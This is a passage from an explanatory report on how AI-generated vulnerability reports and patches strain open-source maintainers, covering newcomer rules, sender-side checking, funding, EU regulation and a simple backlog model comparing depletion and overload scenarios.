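This has affected beginners at DataFusion. Tim Saucer, who works on the project, received three pull requests for the same problem in one day, all apparently unedited AI output. Saucer (2026) says in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* that most such requests come from people with very little experience, many of them students, who probably mean to help. Lamb used to review newcomers' work first, because the project needed more programmers and teaching them was an investment. Lamb (2026) says in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open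 Source Projects* that he will now concentrate on people who use the software. He argues that this hurts beginners less than it once would have, because AI tools can teach them faster than an overworked maintainer can. That may be true of programming in general, but an AI tool is less likely than a maintainer to be able to explain why a project rejected a particular design five years ago.

Other projects restrict what newcomers can propose. The game engine Godot will require anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before proposing a new feature or a large restructuring. According to Godot Engine, newcomers should start with bug fixes and documentation to build trust. The rule would do little to reduce the number of security patches, because those are bug fixes.

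Some maintainers screen pull requests by looking at the author's account. Raskin and colleagues found 82 pull requests that maintainers had flagged or closed because of the author's profile, for example a new account that had opened several requests in a short time. A bot at Transformers also flags new accounts. Such rules save time, but they can also turn away students making their first serious contribution from a new account. Only 4 percent of the pull request authors in the study protested, which could mean that the maintainers were nearly always right or that beginners leave when they are turned away.

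*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares what happened at 294 projects in 2025 with a prediction based on their weekly data from 2023 and 2024. Among people who sent a project only one pull request, the share merged was 18 percent below the prediction. Among regular contributors it was 3.5 percent below. Either the newcomers' patches got worse or maintainers became stricter with strangers, but the data don't show which. Formal AI policies are probably not the main cause, since Hora and colleagues found that 84 of 92 dedicated policy files date from 2026. They also note that nobody yet knows how the newer restrictions affect genuine contributors.

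Today's reviewers were once newcomers, so a project that turns away beginners for two years may save hundreds of hours but later have nobody to replace a reviewer who leaves. Some projects try to avoid this by keeping AI away from the tasks that people learn on. Robles and German report that Firefox and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, reserve their easy first issues for newcomers, and that the Zig programming language project defends its complete ban as protecting its investment in new contributors.

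### Checks by the sender

Google has gone furthest in sending patches automatically. Its OSS-Fuzz service used to send projects only crash reports. Since July 2026, it has also passed each crash and the surrounding code to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a fix. The patching service covers memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, and projects already enrolled receive the patches unless they opt out.

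According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google confirms that each patch compiles and stops the crash, and that the program still passes its functional tests. Google's engineers then read each patch, but only as "a temporary measure during this beta phase". Google has published no figures on how many of the patches maintainers accept.

The automatic checks are the basic ones, and about one in five of a good agent's patches that pass them is still wrong. Suppose this holds for CodeMender and Google's engineers catch 60 percent of the wrong patches. Of 100 patches that pass the checks, 20 are wrong and the engineers stop 12 of those, so maintainers receive 88 patches, of which 8 (9 percent) are wrong. If Google ended the engineers' review without improving anything else, the share would be 20 percent. CodeMender may do better than this, since Google says it tests several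 explanations of each flaw in parallel and applies further validation. Before Google removes its reviewers, it could publish how many patches they have rejected and why.

GitHub and Microsoft focused on checking the findings. In the pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, a Microsoft model scanned six projects, including the image tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. People then reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a solution. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 and released 14 of those fixes.

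The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. That is about an hour for each report they sent if it means one person's working days, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked full time on each project. This range is close to Aniszczyk and colleagues' estimate for triage, so the pilot seems to have moved much of that work from the maintainers to Microsoft. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports were much more efficient.

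Other programmes that check findings by hand have similar results.

| Programme | Reports sent | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot, six projects | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Microsoft's reports to the Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| Cornelißen's scanning service, 15 projects | 120 | about 96 | 80% |
| Anthropic's Glasswing, checked and unchecked reports | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

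The kernel figures come from *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026). Anthropic sent many times more reports, some of them recent, so its low share isn't mainly evidence about checking. All six projects in the pilot had taken part in a GitHub security fund, so they were probably better prepared than most. The first three rows show that maintainers fix most of the reports they receive when the reports are few and checked, but not what would happen if twenty companies each sent 99 checked reports.

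### How far can a sender's review replace a maintainer's?

A careful sender can confirm that the flaw is real, remove duplicates of its own reports, look for the same mistake elsewhere and try to break the patch. These checks don't require inside knowledge of the project, and they account for most of the hours that maintainers lose to false reports.

Senders do worse where the answer depends on what the project wants. For example, maintainers rated many of Anthropic's findings as less serious than Claude had. An outsider may also not know that someone relies on the behaviour a patch changes, and such changes are the most common fault in plausible patches. The wrong patches that Google's engineers miss are therefore likely to be ones that take a maintainer's knowledge to spot. A maintainer can spend less time on the memory error and more on how the patched program handles valid files, but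 should still review the patch.

The maintainer also has to believe that the sender did the checking. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in Valsorda (2026), *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, that outsiders can't usefully help with triage unless the maintainers already trust them. Otherwise, a maintainer has to check everything again and might as well run a model on the code and sort through its output. On this view, checking by the sender saves the most time in long-running programmes with a known team, and almost none when the sender is a stranger, even if the stranger did check.

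According to CNCF, maintainers who know the code are more likely than outsiders to get a good patch from a model, so the best thing a sender can offer may be a reliable proof of concept and the expected result. This is another reason to treat a sender's patch as optional.

### Does the money buy review time?

Much of the new money buys tools, training and computing. In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub announced $5.5 million in cash and Microsoft cloud credits for its Secure Open Source Fund, intended to provide training and expertise. The fund pays $10,000 per project and has supported 188 projects, according to Plushcap's summary of a GitHub post. Projects also receive a three-week security course and follow-up over a year.

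Assuming review costs $100 an hour, a $10,000 grant pays for 100 hours, enough for 20 patches at five hours each. The overloaded project in the earlier example needs ten more hours of review a week, which would cost $52,000 a year. The grant would cover about a fifth of that if the project spent all of it on review.

The PHP Foundation is the clearest case of money turning into review capacity. It pays contractors to work on the PHP programming language, and in 2025 they reviewed or commented on 1,685 community pull requests, about 32 a week. Robertson (2026), in *Who reviews the patch AI helped write?*, cites this figure and suggests that funders ask maintainers where patches wait longest before deciding what to pay for. However, a comment can be much less than a full review, and nobody has compared PHP's waiting times with and without the contractors.

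Money also reaches projects unevenly. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts DataFusion, took in $2.4 million. Neither sum is a review budget, but $2.4 million couldn't pay for much reviewing across Apache's projects.

Companies are spending far more on services for their own customers. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counts at least five industry initiatives announced within about two months. The largest sum he mentions is $5 billion for Lightwell, a project by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat to fix the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's customers run. In October, the companies said Lightwell had found and helped to fix more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries,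 according to Slashdot's *IBM and Red Hat Find More Than 400 New Vulnerabilities* (2026). Customers may get safe versions sooner, but the original maintainers still have to review each fix before everyone else benefits, and Lightwell may send them more fixes to review.

Greg Kroah-Hartman says in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that grants alone won't solve the problem. He puts more hope in OpenSSF, which can help maintainers directly with triage. Money works fastest when it frees people who already know a particular piece of code, because new people need time to learn it. It can do this by paying a volunteer to work fewer hours elsewhere or, as CNCF suggests, by having employers release expert staff from other duties.

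### The Cyber Resilience Act and a US clearinghouse

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a third-party component of its product, such as an open-source library, must report it to the component's maintainer and address it in the product. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer.

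This duty doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, so it can't have helped or harmed maintainers yet. Article 14 of the regulation has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Those notifications go to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to a library's maintainers.

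The duty to share fixes should lead companies to share some patches they now keep to themselves, but it may also give maintainers more to review. Suppose that 50 manufacturers use the image library and find the missing limit with similar AI tools. Each has to report it, and even at ten minutes per duplicate, the 49 repeats would take the maintainers about eight hours. Some manufacturers will also have fixed an old version. A patch for the version with room for 128 colours would be wrong for the current one, and Article 13(6) doesn't require the manufacturer to adapt it, add tests or answer review comments.

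Maintainers don't have to accept any of these patches. The Act generally doesn't cover volunteers who don't sell their software, and it places only light duties on foundations that support open-source projects. It may still help indirectly. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, usually at least five years, which gives them a reason to pay someone who can review patches to the libraries they use.

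Duplicate reports are already a problem without the Act. In May, Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. A shared place to register findings could catch duplicates before they reach a maintainer. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for open-source and critical infrastructure vulnerabilities, but Poireault was still describing it as a future product in September. Whether it relieves maintainers will depend on whether it merges duplicate reports before forwarding them.

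## What should open-source maintainers expect over the next few years?

How long maintainers will need such measures depends on whether the surge in AI-found flaws is temporary. One projection is that the reports come from a stock of old bugs, built up over decades, that will shrink as people find and fix them. The other is that reports will keep rising because the tools are improving, more people are running them, and AI is writing more new code, with new bugs in it. Linus Torvalds and Daniel Stenberg, who each see many of these reports, both think the surge will ease eventually, and they disagree mainly about how soon.

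### Signs that the flood is easing

The most hopeful account comes from BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that lets users load small, checked programs into the running system. On 8 November, Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, relayed BPF developer Alexei Starovoitov's claim that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds called this "lovely if true" and thought most other areas hadn't reached that point. He saw a possible sign that the situation was starting to improve, but told readers not to expect it soon. The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), wrote that the worst may be over, a stronger claim than Torvalds's.

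If fixes outpace reports, the backlog is shrinking. That could happen because fewer reports arrive or because the developers work faster, and Torvalds gives no counts that would show which. The list of changes in his post suggests that faster work was a large part of the reason. Starovoitov alone wrote 40 of them, including 12 that add or change tests, and few projects have anyone who can do that.

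The next few weeks brought no clear relief for the kernel as a whole. Test versions normally shrink as a release approaches, but Torvalds described the fourth as enormous (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4*). The fifth, on 29 November, was still larger than usual. *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC5 Released* (sk, 2026) reports that it held many small fixes for bugs in error-handling code that seldom runs, the sort that language models are good at spotting.

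These sizes are hard to interpret because a team merges a lot of fixes both when it is clearing its backlog and when it is receiving more reports than ever. Linux 7.4 may also be large for a reason besides AI. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, reports that developers expect 7.4 to become a long-term version, one that receives fixes for years, so they have a reason to get their changes in.

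The severity of new findings offers some support for depletion. TechSpot (2026) reports that the vast majority of the kernel's catalogued vulnerabilities are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and old features. Stenberg told an audience in October that new findings in curl tend to be less serious. Anthropic's scan a month later produced 45 findings, none worse than a low-severity vulnerability.

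The average severity of reported flaws could fall because people find the most serious flaws first and fewer remain, or because AI tools make it easy to report minor flaws that nobody used to bother with. Counting only serious flaws avoids this ambiguity, but the counts are very small. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021 before the team confirmed a third in September. Three cases in about five years are too few to show a trend in either direction.

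### Reasons to expect more reports

In the October talk, Stenberg predicted that the tools would improve by somewhere between another 10 and 1,000 percent, and that maintainers would receive more reports. The number of maintainers isn't growing as fast, so he expects longer backlogs and more published vulnerabilities before the wave "probably slows down".

The recent trend supports him. According to TechSpot, kernel maintainers said they received two or three security reports a week two years ago and five to ten a day in 2026, a 12- to 35-fold increase. When curl stopped taking vulnerability reports in July, Stenberg saw no real slowdown in reports to the other security teams he belongs to, which had stayed open.

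Searching is also much cheaper than checking. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products and the half hour is an assumption, but even if checking took a tenth as long, it would cost about 40 times as much as the scan. The person who runs the scan usually pays only for the scan, so the cost of checking does little to discourage them from running another.

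Meanwhile, developers are adding code faster. In May, Torvalds estimated that the last two kernel releases had about 20 percent more changes than those of earlier years (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*). Developers then merged a record 19,671 changes during the Linux 7.4 merge window (Slashdot, *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History*, 2026). Some of these changes remove bugs, and AI review may catch more mistakes before they get in. But if the rate of flaws per change stays the same, 20 percent more changes will bring 20 percent more new flaws.

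The patches are becoming more useful, as de Icaza found at SwiftTerm, and this will encourage people to send more. He values each pull request as evidence that somebody hit a real problem. Before reading a patch line by line, he runs two AI reviewers from different companies on it, which he pays for himself. They regularly find design flaws and rare side effects that he would need hours to trace. If the author of an important fix disappears, he finishes it. He says it is still a problem to spread this way of working to projects whose few maintainers are already overworked.

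His experience with the Godot game engine suggests that some useful patches will never reach the original project. His team keeps 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy of the engine. When he offered one small, tested fix and disclosed how he had used AI, the project rejected it under its rules. He says AI has made a separate copy so easy to maintain that the team can carry on without the Godot project. That saves Godot's reviewers some work, but its other users don't get the fixes.

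### Does finding bugs use them up?

Researchers were debating whether finding and patching vulnerabilities improves software two decades before AI tools were used for it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked in the mid-2000s for evidence of such an improvement. The data could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they do, each fix leaves attackers with nearly as many flaws to find as before.

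Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a detailed history of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported vulnerability had entered the code. This let them separate flaws already present in the first version they studied from those that developers added later. In a total count, new flaws can hide a fall in the number of old ones.

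Old code made up 61 percent of the final version, and old flaws made up 62 percent of the reported vulnerabilities. There was strong statistical evidence that people found the old flaws less often over time, but the decline was slow. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD history to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with age. But the researchers also concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, so they may keep introducing new flaws even after the old ones run out.

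People look for flaws in OpenBSD and Firefox all the time, so the results may not carry over to neglected software. The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) tested for diminishing returns using 292 vulnerability reports from Mozilla, 66 from the Apache web server and 21 from the Tomcat server, and found no decline in the rate of fixes. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A steady rate of fixes could therefore mean that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible, or that more people were working on a shrinking supply.

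AI makes this problem worse because the amount of searching for flaws has grown enormously in a year. Each better model may also make more old flaws realistic to find. The old FFmpeg flaw became findable only when a model could reason about the code. The OpenBSD result is still the best reason to think that unchanged code has a finite supply of flaws, but the decline there was slow, which is a reason not to count on relief within months.

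### Three scenarios for one project

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. Let S be the number of flaws that current tools could find but nobody has reported, n the number of such flaws added each month, d the share of S that people find in a month, and c the number of reports the project can finish in a month. Then

reports this month = d × S,

next month's S = S − d × S + n,

next month's backlog = backlog + d × S − c (or zero, if that is negative).

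"Flaws" here include ordinary bugs that people report as vulnerabilities, since maintainers have to assess those too. The new flaws, n, are those in new code and those that better tools expose in old code.

The table applies this to the overloaded project from the earlier example, which receives eight reports a week (about 35 a month) and can finish six (about 26 a month). These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Every input except the eight reports a week is an assumption.

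| | Depletion | Steady overload | Cheaper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Findable flaws at the start (S) | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| New findable flaws per month (n) | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Share found each month (d) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Reports finished per month (c) | 26 | 26 | 26 for six months, then 37 |
| Backlog at the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Results** | | | |
| New reports in month 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
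| New reports in month 24 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Largest backlog | 72, after 5 months | 192, after 24 months | 97, after 6 months |
| Backlog after 12 months | 37 | 134 | 68 |
| Backlog after 24 months | 0 (cleared in month 16) | 192, still growing | 0 (cleared in month 24) |

In the long run, new reports settle at n a month whatever the size of the original stock, because S stops changing only when people find flaws as fast as new ones appear. A project therefore recovers without extra help only if n is smaller than c. The size of the original stock determines how bad the next year or two will be.

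In the overload scenario, new reports fall from 35 to 30 a month while the backlog almost quadruples. A maintainer who tracked only new reports would think things were improving.

More searching would at first increase the backlog in the depletion scenario. If people found 20 percent of the flaws each month instead of 10, the project would receive 70 reports in the first month, and the backlog would peak at about 175 and not clear until month 22. Users would still be better off if the maintainers dealt with the serious reports first, since fewer flaws would be left for attackers to discover.

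New models could also prolong the backlog in this scenario. If one comes out after a year and exposes another 150 old flaws, the backlog, which had fallen to 37, rises again to 49, and the project clears it in month 25 instead of month 16. Several such releases in two years would make depletion look much like steady overload.

The 10 percent discovery rate, which means that people find half of the original flaws in under seven months, is probably the least certain assumption. In OpenBSD, the median flaw survived 2.6 years, which corresponds to a discovery rate of about 2.2 percent a month. At that rate, a project would need to start with nearly 1,600 flaws to receive 35 reports in the first month. Its backlog would then peak at more than 130 towards the end of the second year. AI tools surely search faster than people did in the early 2000s, but nobody has measured how much faster for a whole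 project.

In the third scenario, maintainers still have 30 hours a week, but from month 7 each report takes about three and a half hours instead of five. Reusable test harnesses, a written threat model or reports that come with the expected result could plausibly save that much time, and De Icaza's account suggests that AI review can too. The model doesn't count the extra wrong fixes that hurried reviews let through, so the saving has to come from work that maintainers no longer need to do.

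### Large, small and abandoned projects

Large funded projects can raise c by assigning more people. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* notes that the kernel is well staffed, unlike most open-source projects, so what happens in BPF may not happen elsewhere. Large funded projects also add the most new code, which keeps n high. They will most likely have a heavy but manageable load, with trouble in the parts where only a few people can judge a change. Tom's Hardware reported the resignation of the kernel's memory-management reviewer in the same month as the good news from BPF.

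Small volunteer projects often have the advantage that their code hardly changes. Suppose the image library contains 60 flaws that today's tools could find, adds none, and has a maintainer who can finish two reports a month. If 10 percent of the remaining undiscovered flaws are reported each month, six reports arrive in the first month. The backlog peaks at 19, more than nine months of work, and clears in month 29. The maintainer will receive no more than 60 reports unless better tools expose other flaws, so outside help for a year or two could solve most of the problem. Such help would do less for a small project that uses AI to add features quickly, because the project would keep adding flaws after the helpers left.

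Maintainers of a project like this should plan for a bad two years. During that time, they can avoid increasing n by declining new features, which would add code that someone has to defend later. They can also take breaks. After curl's month without vulnerability reports, Stenberg described the maintainers as rested and back at work they enjoyed, with virtually no downside for the people involved. He doesn't yet know whether attackers benefited, and a pause only delays reports. But a month's delay may harm users less than permanently losing a reviewer.

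In an abandoned project, c is zero. If the image library had no maintainer, people would find about 55 of the 60 flaws within two years, and nobody would fix any of them in the original project. Disclosure deadlines would pass without a patch, so finders would publish many of the details. The number of new reports would fall in the second year, as in the depletion scenario, even though the library would be more dangerous to use.

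For such code, the choice is between finding a new maintainer and deleting it. The kernel's developers have begun deleting it. TechSpot reports that earlier in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, an old digital telephone standard, which together had dozens of catalogued vulnerabilities. sk describes the removal of another legacy driver in November. Deleting unused code takes far less review than repairing it, and also removes the flaws nobody has found. A library that thousands of products have copied is harder to delete. Companies could maintain their own patched copies more cheaply than before, but each would have to check the patches itself.

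### Figures that would show which scenario is under way

| Figure | Depletion | Steady overload | Cheaper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reports per month | Fall below what the project can finish | Stay above it | Stay high |
| Backlog | Rises, then falls | Keeps growing | Falls although reports stay high |
| Jump in reports after a new model comes out | Smaller each time | As large as before | Either |
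| Hours per finished report | Little change | Little change | Fall |
| Share of merged fixes that need a second fix | Little change | May rise as reviewers hurry | No rise |

Starovoitov's claim about BPF concerns only the second row. If the kernel published new and finished reports separately for each subsystem, outsiders could tell whether BPF is in the first scenario or the third. Without the last row, a project that approves patches carelessly would look the same as one that has found a way to check them with less effort.

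The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor guide, although it is the easiest figure to find. An overloaded project publishes advisories only as fast as it can assess reports. In the model, the project finishes assessing 26 reports a month for the first 15 months under both depletion and steady overload, so its published total would look much the same in either case. A rising total can be good news if it means maintainers have caught up.

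Maintainers can learn more from how old each flaw was when reported, which Stenberg plots for curl. If reports keep coming and most concern code written in the past year, people are adding flaws as fast as others find them, and the project should check new code more strictly before merging it. If most concern code from ten years ago, better tools are still exposing old flaws, and stricter checks on new code won't reduce the reports much.

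Duplicates can help to estimate how many flaws are left. Suppose two people search the same code independently. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second person found half of the first person's flaws, so they probably found about half of all the flaws. That makes 60 in total:

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the two have found 50 different flaws, which leaves about ten still to be found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

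The estimate is too low if both people use the same tools, because they will find the same flaws however many others remain. New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, warns that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day. The heavy duplication that Torvalds complained about in May is therefore weak evidence that the kernel is running out of flaws. For a better estimate, a project could ask for scans with models from two different developers, compare the results, and repeat this whenever a much stronger model appears.
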